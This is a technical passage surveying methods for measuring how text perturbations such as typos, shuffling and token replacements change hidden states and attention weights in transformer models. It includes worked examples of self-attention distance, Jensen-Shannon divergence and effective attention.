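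CKA also requires both tables to have the same number of rows. Chan and colleagues cut every text to 128 tokens to meet this requirement, but they point out that doing so doesn't restore the correspondence between rows. Their CKA scores for typos, random characters, replaced words and synonyms therefore reflect both the new tokenization and the change in the representations. Replacing whole tokens at random avoids this problem because the number of tokens stays the same. Shuffling also preserves the number, but the rows still need to be put back in their original order, and Chan and colleagues don't describe doing this.

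Alleman and colleagues average the vectors of a word's pieces, which gives one vector per word however the tokenizer splits it. This works for typos within words, but not for a missing space. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) averages all the vectors in each text and compares only the two averages. This avoids having to match vectors between the texts, but it dilutes local changes. If one vector in a text of 100 tokens moves, the average moves a hundredth as far. Movements in opposite directions also cancel out.

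### How one edit reaches the other tokens

How far an edit to one word affects the others in BERT depends on how strongly the layers mix the tokens. Brunner and colleagues calculated each input token's share of the influence on a hidden vector from gradients:

c(i, j) = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Here eⱼ is the hidden vector at position j and xᵢ is the input vector of token i. Dividing by the total over all input tokens makes the shares sum to 1.

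After the first layer, the median contribution of a token to the vector at its own position was only 30.6 percent. It fell to 14.4 percent at layer 6 and 10.7 percent at the final layer. An equal split would give each token much less, 1.7 percent, in examples with an average of 58 tokens. In the first three layers, a token was always the largest contributor to its own vector. By layer 6, some other token contributed more at 18 percent of positions.

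At every depth, a token's closest neighbors influenced it more than other surrounding tokens did, but their share of the influence shrank in later layers, where tokens more than ten positions away gained influence. We should therefore expect an edit to affect the neighboring words first and then the rest of the sentence.

These shares don't show whether the total disturbance grows or shrinks, because they are defined to sum to 1 in every layer. Also, gradients describe the response to tiny changes, while replacing a word changes its entire input vector.

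### From the first layer to the last

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) tracked the effects of token replacements through the layers of a BERT model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced one token at a time with the most similar token in the vocabulary and kept the five replacements per review that shifted the input vectors least. Most of these involved punctuation marks or numbers. Replacing rare words caused larger shifts, perhaps because these words have no close substitutes.

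Across 500 reviews, the average Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed states grew with depth and fell only at the last of the 12 layers. The distances also varied more with depth, so the later layers responded less predictably. The two mildest replacements moved the states less than the other three, whose effects were almost the same.

Longer vectors are less likely to explain this growth in BERT than in Qwen, because BERT normalizes its vectors at the end of every layer. But the selection of replacements may exaggerate the growth. Conti and colleagues chose them because their effects at the input were unusually small, which left a lot of room for the effects to rise.

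They also looked up which input vector was closest to a hidden vector at each layer. For the word "ashamed" in one review, the closest was "ashamed" itself up to layer 9, with "embarrassed" and "shame" usually next. At layer 10 the closest was the end-of-input marker, and by layer 12 the five closest tokens included "2005" and "courses". Brunner and colleagues could still recover most tokens from BERT's last layer with a learned function, so this shift probably reflects a change in how the vectors encode the word more than a loss of the word.

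Conti and colleagues attribute the drop at the last layer to training for classification. That may be part of the reason, but similar drops occur in text-generating models. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added a small random vector to the input vector of a single token in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. A 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model behaved the same way.

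Jaca and colleagues also examined which parts of a layer enlarge a disturbance. A change in the input affects an attention head's output in two ways:

change in output ≈ (change in A) × V + A × (change in V)

The second term is a weighted average of the changes in the value vectors, so it can't be larger than the largest of those changes. The first term has no such limit, because when the weights shift, the head draws on different tokens. Jaca and colleagues calculated the most that each component could stretch a disturbance, and for both attention and the feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) this factor was above 1 in every layer. Normalization works against this stretching because it divides each vector by its size and removes the part of the disturbance that points along the vector.

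A perturbation can cause a large change at the decision position, where the model chooses its answer. *Say What You Know* (2026) injected a perturbation ahead of the visual tokens in a model that handles images and text. The relative change at the decision position was about 0.9 percent after the first layer, 10 percent at layer 8 and nearly 40 percent at layer 16. It peaked at 54 to 59 percent around layer 24 and fell to between 40 and 44 percent at the last layer.

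### A worst-case bound

A Lipschitz bound guarantees that a function's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives such a bound for changes in tokenization. For example, the word "revolution" can be a single token or the sequence "re", "v", "ol", "ution". Switching between them is a surface edit that leaves every character unchanged.

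For a transformer with one layer, and two token sequences s₁ and s₂ that differ in at most k positions, the bound is:

‖f(s₁) − f(s₂)‖ ≤ √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d−1))² · C₁ · C₂ · √k

C₁ = 1 + ‖W_O‖ · √H · max over heads of [‖W_V‖ · (4n/√(d/H) · ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_K‖ + 1)]

C₂ = (1 + ‖W_FFN‖) · ‖W_out‖

The norm of a matrix here is the most that it can stretch a vector. The terms have the following roles:

- √2 · √k is the size of the edit. We can write a token as a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks its place in the vocabulary. Two such lists for different tokens are √2 apart, and changes in k positions combine to √(2k).
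- ‖W‖ is the most that the table of token embeddings can stretch this difference.
- (d/(d−1))² is almost exactly 1 for realistic models. With d = 768 features it is 1.003.
- C₁ covers attention. The 1 at the start accounts for the input that bypasses the attention step. In the inner bracket, the long term covers the shift in attention weights and grows with the number of tokens n, while the 1 covers the averaging of changed values. H is the number of heads, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the matrices that produce the queries, keys, values and combined output.
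- C₂ covers the feed-forward network and the final output layer.

The bound is of little use as a prediction. If every matrix had a norm of only 1, in a model with 768 features, 12 heads and 128 tokens, C₁ would be 1 + √12 × (4 × 128/8 + 1), or about 226, and C₂ would be 2. The bound for a single changed token would then be about 641. If the outputs are probabilities, no two of them can be more than √2 apart, so the bound would allow any possible change in the output. Steger and colleagues omit n from their theorem but include it in the inequality in their proof. Without n, the bound would be about 17.6, still far too high to be informative.

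The worst-case bound is larger for a model with many layers, because the layers' factors multiply. If each of twelve layers could stretch a disturbance tenfold, together they could stretch it by up to a factor of a trillion. Jaca and colleagues instead measured disturbances that leveled off and then shrank, even though the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer could have enlarged them. A worst-case bound assumes that the disturbance always points in the most damaging direction, but in practice it rarely does.

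The proof also assumes that an edit changes at most k positions. But splitting a token pushes every later token to a new position, so k would have to include all the shifted tokens.

Steger and colleagues compared hidden states for different tokenizations of common words, after scaling the vectors to the same length, and found smaller distances in models trained on randomly varied tokenizations. Their answers were also more robust. On questions about the letters in words, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the standard tokenization fell from 94 to 6.1 percent accuracy when an attacker chose the tokenization. A version trained with one form of random variation still reached 69.6 percent under attack.

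### Typos and other noise in larger models

Labiosa and colleagues measured how ordinary text noise spreads through five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. They corrupted math problems with typos, scanning errors, changes to spaces and capitals, speech-like substitutions and homophones. At each layer they computed 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average clean vector and the average perturbed vector.

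In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence was largest in the early layers, and between 21 and 60 percent of it had disappeared by the last layer, depending on the model and the type of noise. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, the divergence started small and grew. Almost none of the initial divergence disappeared, except with homophones, where 35 to 40 percent did.

Divergence increased more with depth in larger models of the same family. Labiosa and colleagues divided the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers by the average in the shallowest third. This ratio was 1.59 for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 with 7 billion and 4.10 with 14 billion. For Llama models, it was 2.08 with 1 billion parameters and 5.29 with 8 billion.

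This doesn't necessarily conflict with the late decline that Jaca and colleagues observed, because a disturbance can shrink in the last few layers and still be larger there than near the input. The measures also differ, and Labiosa and colleagues did not standardize the features before computing cosines. If a few dominant features are stronger in some models or layers than in others, part of the contrast between the models could come from the measure. However, in Phi-3.5 and Mistral, the two models that Labiosa and colleagues compared across tasks, the profiles were nearly the same for mathematics problems, exam questions and a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

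### Comparing six kinds of perturbation

Chan and colleagues applied six perturbations to the same 300 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-2. They randomly replaced characters, tokens or words, replaced characters with ones from adjacent keys to imitate typos, substituted synonyms, or shuffled the tokens within a continuous stretch of text. They reported results at perturbation rates of 5, 30 and 50 percent for four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but computed CKA layer by layer only for the smallest GPT-2.

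CKA generally fell as the rate of perturbation rose. Random characters and typos produced the lowest similarity to the clean text, and shuffling left it comparatively high. The same rate does different amounts of damage depending on the type of perturbation, so this gap doesn't show that GPT-2 copes better with shuffling than with typos. If each character has a 5 percent chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23 percent chance of containing at least one error, and at a rate of 30 percent that chance rises to 83 percent. Shuffling at 30 percent affects a stretch of about 38 tokens out of 128, and GPT-2's vectors for all earlier tokens stay the same. Random characters and typos also change the tokenization, which lowers their scores further.

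At the higher perturbation rates, random characters and typos lowered the intrinsic dimension in GPT-2's early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other perturbation. This may be because corrupted words break into short fragments that recur throughout the text, so their vectors cluster, whereas tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary are mostly unrelated to each other.

The profiles also differed between model families. At a rate of 30 percent, random tokens or words changed intrinsic dimension more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen2.5 models, but GPT-2's predictions worsened less. Chan and colleagues measured this with the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives the actual text a lower probability. For random tokens, it rose by 0.86 less in GPT-2 than in Qwen2.5. The comparison is only approximate because the two families split text differently, but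 it does not support the idea that a larger geometric change means greater damage.

The most controlled comparison involved HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to find replacement tokens that make the text harder to predict. Chan and colleagues made a control text by putting random tokens in the same positions, so the two versions differed only in the choice of replacements. At a replacement rate of 30 percent, HotFlip lowered GPT-2's CKA and raised the intrinsic dimension more than the random tokens did. The negative log-likelihood was also higher with HotFlip, at 11.03 compared with 8.52.

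## How is self-attention distance computed, and what does a score mean?

Self-attention distance compares attention matrices, instead of vectors, before and after a sentence is shuffled. It measures how much a head's weights on particular words change, relative to the difference that would result from matching the words at random.

### Comparing one row

Each head produces a four-by-four attention matrix for "the movie was great" and another for its shuffle, "movie the great was". The third row of the shuffled matrix belongs to "great". Suppose it contains the weights 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which go to "movie", "the", "great" and "was" in that order. Hessel and Schofield first put the rows and columns back in the original order. With invented weights for the clean sentence, the two rows for "great" are:

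| Weight from "great" to | the | movie | was | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Shuffled, back in order | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each row is a probability distribution, since its weights are positive and sum to 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the difference between two such distributions, p and q, by comparing each with their average, m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2

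KL(p‖m) = Σⱼ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ / mⱼ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. In the example, m is (0.10, 0.55, 0.15, 0.20). "The" and "great" have the same weight in both rows and contribute nothing, so only "movie" and "was" matter:

KL(p‖m) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.55) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.15) = 0.0168

KL(q‖m) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.55) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.15) = 0.0143

The average of the two is about 0.016 bits. If we had not reordered the columns, we would have compared the weight on "the" with the weight on "movie", and the divergence would have been 0.26 bits.

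The divergence is 0 for identical rows and 1 bit for rows with weight on entirely different words. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses natural logarithms, which make the maximum ln 2, about 0.693. The logarithm base doesn't affect self-attention distance, because the distance is a ratio of two divergences.

The same shift in weight can produce different divergences. Here 0.1 of the weight moved from "movie" to "was", which already had 0.1. If "was" had started with no weight and "the" with 0.2, the same shift would have given 0.053 bits, more than three times as much. The measure is therefore especially sensitive when a head gives weight to words that previously had none.

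### Dividing by a random reordering

Suppose the other three rows have divergences of 0.010, 0.030 and 0.024 bits. The average over all four rows is 0.020 bits, which is hard to interpret without knowing how different two mismatched matrices would be. Hessel and Schofield estimate this by putting the rows and columns of the shuffled matrix in a random order instead of the correct one and recomputing the average. If that gives 0.25 bits, the self-attention distance is 0.020 / 0.25 = 0.08.

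In symbols, for sentence x, layer l and head h:

AD(x, l, h) = E[DS(A(x), A(X′))] / E[RND(A(x), A(X′))]

A(x) is the head's clean attention matrix, and A(X′) is its matrix for a random shuffle X′. DS ("de-shuffled") is the average row divergence after restoring the correct order, and RND is the same average after a random reordering. E is again an average over random shuffles. Hessel and Schofield average the numerator and denominator separately before dividing.

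The baseline adjusts for how sharply a head focuses. If a head gives nearly all its weight to one word per row, and a different word in each row, randomly reordering the rows produces a divergence close to 1 bit, so 0.020 bits is a small change. If a head spreads its weight almost evenly, even mismatched rows are similar, so the baseline is low. With a baseline of 0.04 bits, the same 0.020 bits would give a distance of 0.5.

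This adjustment is unreliable when a head's attention is very close to uniform. The numerator and denominator might be 0.0008 and 0.0010 bits, which gives a distance of 0.8 even though the weights have hardly changed. For a perfectly uniform head, the ratio is 0 divided by 0. The raw divergence is therefore worth reporting next to the ratio.

### Repeated words

In "the dog bit the man", either "the" in the shuffled sentence could correspond to the first "the" in the clean one. There are therefore two valid ways to restore the original order, and Hessel and Schofield use the one with the lower divergence. If each word w occurs n_w times, the number of valid orders is the product of the factorials n_w!. A sentence with three copies of "the", two of "of" and no other repeated words has 3! × 2! = 12 valid orders.

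Picking the best of 12 orders lowers the divergence partly by luck, so the method also searches an equal number of random orders for the baseline to keep the comparison fair. When there are more than 16 valid orders, the method samples 16 of them, which can exclude the order that reverses the shuffle. For example, five copies of "the" allow 120 valid orders, so a sample of 16 has only a 13 percent chance of including the correct one. The measured distance may therefore be too high in long texts with many repeated function words.

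### What scores of 0 and 1 mean

The distance is 0 if every word attends to the same words with the same weights after shuffling, and 1 if restoring the correct order makes the attention matrices no more similar than a random order does.

A score of 1 doesn't necessarily mean that shuffling disrupted a head, because a head can get this score by doing exactly the same thing in both sentences. For example, suppose a head always attends to the previous token. "Great" attends to "was" in the original sentence and to "the" in the shuffled one. The head's matrix is identical in both runs because it depends only on position. Putting the shuffled sentence's matrix back in the original word order then scrambles it by a random permutation, as the baseline does. The numerator and denominator of the formula are therefore equal on average, and the distance is exactly 1 if no words repeat. The same is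 true of any head whose weights depend only on position.

Conversely, a head whose weights depend only on word identity has a distance of 0. Whether a higher or lower distance is better depends on how much the task relies on word order, as with token identifiability.

Averaging over the whole model can hide these differences. Two heads with distances of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two heads at 0.5, but in the first pair, one head's attention could follow words and the other's could follow positions. Hessel and Schofield found that heads in BERT and RoBERTa vary a lot in their sensitivity to order, and they plotted each head separately, which gives 144 values for BERT-base.

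What a score means also depends on the layer. In the first layer, a head computes its weights from input vectors that differ only in their position embeddings. Heads in later layers receive vectors that earlier layers have already changed, so a high distance in layer 10 could come from the head itself or from a change in an earlier layer, such as layer 3.

### Removing position embeddings

If an encoder's position embeddings were set to zero, the distance would be exactly 0 in every head and layer, whatever the model had learned.

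To see why, write the input vectors as the rows of a table X. Shuffling the sentence multiplies this table by a permutation matrix P, which rearranges the rows. The queries and keys are then PQ and PK instead of Q and K, so the table of scores changes from QKᵀ to:

(PQ)(PK)ᵀ = P QKᵀ Pᵀ

The scores are the same numbers as before, with their rows and columns rearranged. The softmax works on each row separately and doesn't depend on the order of the entries, so the attention matrix changes from A to PAPᵀ. Restoring the original order means multiplying by Pᵀ on the left and P on the right. Because PᵀP leaves everything in place, this gives back A exactly:

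Pᵀ(PAPᵀ)P = A

The head's output is PAPᵀ × PV = PAV, which is the original output with its rows rearranged. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so it preserves the new row order, as *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) also shows. The second layer therefore receives the same vectors in a different order, and the same argument applies to every later layer. BERT's segment embeddings don't affect the result as long as each word stays in its own segment. Repeated words don't affect it either, because two copies of "the" have identical vectors without position embeddings and are interchangeable.

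This means that any distance above 0 in an ordinary encoder comes from its position information. It also lets researchers test their software by setting an encoder's position embeddings to zero. If the distance then differs from 0 by more than rounding error, the reordering contains a mistake.

A distance of 0 doesn't show that a model is capable. Even an encoder with random weights has a distance of 0 if its position embeddings are zero, and Cirrincione proves in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) that a transformer without position information can't solve any task that depends on word order.

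### The causal mask raises the distance

*Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out that the derivation doesn't work for decoder-only models. The causal mask in these models hides later tokens, so shuffling changes which words a token can attend to.

Suppose a decoder-only model has no position embeddings, and one of its heads gives equal weight to every visible token. This head has no preference for any word or position, but its attention rows still change:

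| Word | Visible in the original | Visible after shuffling | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | movie, the | 0.31 |
| movie | the, movie | movie | 0.31 |
| was | the, movie, was | all four | 0.14 |
| great | all four | movie, the, great | 0.14 |

The average is 0.22 bits. Since the head's matrix depends only on position, the mask alone makes its self-attention distance over many shuffles equal to 1, which is supposed to indicate a random relationship.

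For a word that only loses visible tokens, we can calculate the effect exactly. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) compares full attention with a version that drops some tokens and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. It proves that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two depends only on α, the share of the weight that the dropped tokens had. The formula works out to:

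JSD = ½ [α + (1 − α) log₂((2 − 2α)/(2 − α)) + log₂(2/(2 − α))]

Hiding tokens that held a quarter of the attention weight gives a distance of 0.14 bits, as in the row for "great". Hiding half the weight gives 0.31 bits, and hiding 90 percent gives 0.76. Before shuffling, the last word of a sentence can attend to every token in it, so the formula applies directly to that word if the attention scores stay the same.

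The mask also affects attention weights by limiting how many tokens are visible. The softmax divides each score's exponential by a sum over all visible tokens, and this sum has more terms for later positions. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) measured how much attention depends on absolute position in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Among the first five tokens, the mask accounted for 49 to 80 percent of this effect, depending on the model. The total effect became small after about 25 tokens.

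For shuffled text, however, the problem persists in longer sentences. A random shuffle reverses the order of any two tokens half the time, so on average half of the word pairs that could carry attention in the original have a weight of zero after shuffling.

Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention from all later tokens, can make this worse. Llama and Mistral add a start marker to every input, and Ruscio and colleagues found that the sink follows this marker. Qwen-2.5-3B has no such marker, so its sink falls on whatever token comes first. In one head in layer 5, later tokens gave the first token 99.1 percent of their weight on average. Shuffling usually puts a different word first. If 99 percent of a row's weight moves from the old first word to the new one, the divergence is more than 0.9 bits, even though the head still attends to the first token.

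A start marker that stays in place can have the opposite effect. If it receives 90 percent of the weight in every row of both runs, the remaining 10 percent can add at most 0.1 bits of divergence per row, even if the head attends to completely different words. If the random reordering can move the marker, each row with a misplaced marker has a divergence of at least 0.53 bits. The distance in a long sentence would then be at most about 0.2. Removing the marker's column and rescaling each row avoids this.

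A researcher can reduce the mask's effect by comparing only the words that a token can attend to in both runs, after rescaling their weights to sum to 1. For the uniform head in the table, every row's divergence would then be 0. This correction is incomplete because the vectors in later layers still depend on what each token could attend to in earlier layers. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that a causal mask without position encoding was enough to produce a bias toward the start of the sequence, and that this bias did not occur without the mask.

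Edits that don't shift any token's position don't have this problem. If a single-token synonym replaces "movie", each position can still attend to the same positions as before.

### Relative entropy

Alleman and colleagues measure attention changes with relative entropy instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They compare each clean row a with the perturbed row ã directly and average over the T tokens:

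Δa = (1/T) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log(aᵢⱼ / ãᵢⱼ)

Alleman and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence for sentences in which two adjacent words had swapped places. Relative entropy is simpler but not symmetric. For the two rows for "great", it is 0.058 bits from clean to shuffled and 0.068 in the other direction. It also becomes infinite if a word with some weight in the clean row has none in the perturbed row. This shouldn't happen in an encoder, where the softmax gives every token at least a little weight, but it routinely does when a decoder-only model processes shuffled text. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each row with the average of the two, which is above zero wherever either row is. Alleman and colleagues don't divide by a random baseline, so their values are harder to compare between focused and diffuse heads.

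Neither divergence shows whether the order of a head's most attended tokens has changed, so *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) adds a rank correlation. For example, a row that changes from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) has a relative entropy of 0.27 bits, but its order stays the same, so the rank correlation is 1. A row that changes from (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) to (0.30, 0.34, 0.36) has a relative entropy of 0.016 bits and a rank correlation of −1, because its order reverses. The paper uses both kinds of measure to compare models trained on clean and noisy data as they process the same text, so the tokens already match.

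### Change in attention entropy

Chan and colleagues ask only whether attention has become more spread out. They calculate the entropy of each row, which is 0 if all the weight is on one token and highest if every visible token has the same weight. The row at position i, counting from 0, can see i + 1 tokens, so its maximum entropy is log(i + 1). They divide by this maximum, average over all L positions except the first, and subtract the clean result from the perturbed one:

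Ĥ = (1/(L−1)) Σᵢ Hᵢ / log(i + 1), ΔH = Ĥ(perturbed) − Ĥ(clean)

The normalized entropy of the rows for "great", which each cover four tokens, rises from 0.79 to 0.88, so the head has become slightly less focused.

This measure doesn't require matching tokens, so it works for typos, insertions and other edits that change the length of the text. The division also corrects for the number of visible tokens under a causal mask. But the measure can't detect a change in which tokens receive the attention. If the weights from "great" to "movie" (0.6) and "the" (0.1) were swapped, the entropy would stay the same, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be 0.29 bits.

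Averages over heads are especially misleading here because different kinds of heads respond differently. When Chan and colleagues shuffled 30 percent of the text given to GPT-2, heads that normally attend to the previous token tended to have lower entropy changes than other heads (a correlation of −0.67). Induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, tended to have higher ones (0.61). The correlations were weaker for synonym substitutions, at −0.20 and 0.33.

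### Pooling attention over segments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, define a measure for models that write a text based on a source, such as a summary of an article. They divide the output and the source into segments, typically at punctuation marks. For each output segment g_u and source segment s_v, they add up the attention that goes to the source segment and average over the tokens in the output segment:

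C_uv = (1/|g_u|) Σ_{i∈g_u} Σ_{j∈s_v} A_ij

Segment-level attention reallocation is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the clean and perturbed rows of this smaller table:

r_u = JSD(C_u(clean), C_u(perturbed))

Suppose an output segment has two tokens, which give 0.7 and 0.5 of their attention weight to the first of two source segments. Averaging across the tokens gives a pooled row of (0.6, 0.4). If a typo in the source changes this row to (0.5, 0.5), the reallocation is 0.007 bits.

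A typo may split a word into three tokens, but this doesn't affect the calculation because the method adds up the attention to all of a segment's tokens. The method can also handle paraphrases if the researcher can match the source segments by meaning. If each segment is a single word, the method becomes a version of self-attention distance that tolerates typos, although it has no random baseline.

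Pooling attention weights by segment hides shifts of attention within a segment. If "the dog bit the man" is one segment, a head that switches from "dog" to "man" has a reallocation of 0. In decoder-only models, output tokens also attend to earlier output tokens, so the pooled weights sum to 1 only if the segments include those tokens. Otherwise, the weights need rescaling.

Li and colleagues use the measure to motivate a training method that limits how much fine-tuning changes the attention weights. They call the measure a diagnostic proxy and leave direct measurements to future work, so there is no evidence yet about what values are typical.

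### Attention to the damaged tokens

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure for typos, the diversion ratio, which is the share of attention that goes to corrupted tokens. Swapping adjacent letters in 30 percent of the words in a prompt gave a ratio of 0.527 in Qwen3.5-9B, 0.299 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.211 in Mistral-7B and 0.172 in Llama-3.1-8B. Inserting filler words such as "um" gave ratios below 0.025.

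The diversion ratio requires a baseline, though it needs no matching. If three of ten single-token words contain typos and each splits into three tokens, 9 of the 16 tokens are corrupted. A head that attended to every token equally would have a ratio of 0.56. Zhu and colleagues report that the ratio often exceeds the corrupted tokens' share of the prompt, and this excess is better evidence of diverted attention than the ratio itself.

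| Measure | Suitable edits | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention distance | Shuffling in encoders, replacements that keep the number of tokens | Inflated by the causal mask when words move |
| Relative entropy | The same, if no weight falls to zero | Depends on direction, can be infinite |
| Change in attention entropy | Any edit | Misses changes of target |
| Segment-level reallocation | Typos, insertions, paraphrases with matching segments | Misses movement within a segment |
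| Diversion ratio | Typos and insertions | Misses changes among the undamaged tokens |

All these measures describe only the attention weights, and a change in the weights need not produce an equally large change in the head's output.

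## Does a change in attention weights mean that the computation has changed?

A change in attention weights does not necessarily mean that the computation has changed. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, and two very different sets of weights can give the same sum. A large change in the weights may therefore have no effect on the rest of the model, and a small change may affect it a lot. Brunner and colleagues proved that on long inputs, there are almost always different sets of weights that give the same sum.

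### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues write a head's output as AT. A is the attention matrix, and T has one row per token, which is the token's value vector after the layer has converted it back to the model's full width. The proof has four steps:

1. A value vector has d entries, 64 in BERT-base. T is computed from these vectors, so at most d of its rows can be independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This number of independent rows is the rank of T.
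2. If the text has more than d tokens, some rows of T are redundant. With t tokens, there are then lists of t numbers x, not all zero, for which xT = 0. These lists form a space with at least t − d dimensions, called the null space. Adding x to a row of A leaves the output exactly the same.
3. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of x must sum to 0. This adds one equation, which leaves at least t − d − 1 dimensions.
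4. The new weights can't be negative. But the softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so there is always room to add a small enough multiple of x.

For example, take three tokens with one-dimensional values of 1, 2 and 3. Here t − d − 1 = 1, so there is one direction in which the weights can move freely. It is (1, −2, 1), whose entries sum to 0 and whose product with the values is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. Starting from weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), we can add 0.2 times this list:

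| Weights | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between these rows is 0.12 bits. The weights (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) also both give an output of 2, and their divergence is 0.86 bits, close to the maximum of 1.

A small change in attention weights can also change the output a lot. If the third value were 103 instead of 3, moving 0.02 of the weight from the second token to the third would raise the output by 2.02. The divergence would be only 0.0005 bits, because it depends on the weights alone.

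### The proof applies only to long inputs

With a head dimension of 64, the proof applies only to inputs of at least 66 tokens. The average CoLA or MNLI example is much shorter, so the proof doesn't apply to most of them. It is therefore not a strong objection to Hessel and Schofield's self-attention distances for BERT, which mostly come from short sentences.

The proof is much more relevant to the long prompts that people give to current language models. Even with a head dimension of 128, a prompt of 2,000 tokens leaves at least 1,871 dimensions in which the last token's attention weights can change without affecting the head's output. Earlier tokens in a decoder-only model have fewer such dimensions because they attend to fewer tokens. With a head dimension of 64, the proof does not establish any such freedom at the first 65 positions, however long the prompt is.

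Even in short inputs, a change in attention weights does not always mean that the computation has changed. If "movie" and "film" have nearly the same value vector in a ten-word sentence, a head can move weight from one to the other with almost no effect on its output.

### Could the head actually produce the other weights?

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that the proof covers only how the head turns weights into an output. The head must also be able to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys. The matrix of attention scores, QKᵀ, has rank at most equal to the key size, which is also 64 in a standard head. This limit rules out many attention matrices that the original proof allows.

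Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether an attention head could have produced alternative weights. They trained a one-layer transformer to classify film reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each review. Every alternative required a table of scores with a rank above 64, which the head could not have produced. But they had changed every row at random, which makes a high rank very likely. The head might still be able to produce more carefully chosen alternatives, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights can be non-unique.

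The objection also matters less for perturbation experiments. The head actually produced both the clean and perturbed matrices, so the only question is whether the difference between them affects the output.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose two changes to the architecture. The first uses smaller keys, which further restricts the possible scores. The second gives every head value vectors as wide as the token embeddings (512 entries in their model) and adds the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. With the second change, the null space was empty for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. This limit was below 512, perhaps because words with related meanings have similar vectors, which makes some rows of T redundant.

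Neither change reduced accuracy in general. With a key size of 64, the wide-value model classified 87.7 percent of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 80.3 percent for the standard design. With a key size of 8, both designs exceeded 88 percent. However, these were small models trained from scratch on classification, and the wide-value version had more parameters, so either change might still reduce accuracy in a large language model.

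### Effective attention

For existing models, Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect. They split each row of A into a part inside the null space of T and a part at right angles to it. The second part, called effective attention, produces the entire output:

effective attention = A − (projection of A onto the null space of T)

In the example with values of 1, 2 and 3, the two very different rows of weights have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). Apart from rounding, this gives the same output as before, 0.14 × 1 + 0.29 × 2 + 0.43 × 3 = 2.

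On Wikipedia text, raw and effective attention in BERT were identical for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, but their correlation fell as inputs lengthened to 128 tokens. The null space grows with input length, so more of the raw attention has no effect on the output.

Effective attention has drawbacks as a measure of stability. Its entries can be negative and may not sum to 1 (they sum to 0.86 in the example), so we can't compute a Jensen-Shannon divergence from them. They are also hard to interpret as token importance. In the example, the third token has the highest effective weight only because it has the largest value, and with one-dimensional values it would have the highest effective weight whatever the raw weights were. An edit also changes the value vectors as well as the weights, so the clean and perturbed runs have different null spaces.

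A simpler option is to put the tokens back in their original order and then multiply the change in weights by the clean values, (A′ − A)V. This gives the change in the head's output that the new weights would cause on their own. If it is close to zero, the shift in attention made little direct difference, however large the divergence was.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are often tokens that carry little meaning. In BERT, the main one is the separator, a marker at the end of each text segment. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) suggests that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do almost nothing. A head can't do this by setting all its weights to zero, because they must sum to 1.

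Results on effective attention support this explanation. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) trained BERT on five tasks and classified the patterns in its attention matrices. On the paraphrase task MRPC, 31.8 percent of the raw matrices but only 13 percent of the effective ones had vertical stripes, which appear when most tokens attend to the same few. The separator and punctuation lost most of their weight on every task except SST-2, whose short film-review extracts leave little or no null space to remove.

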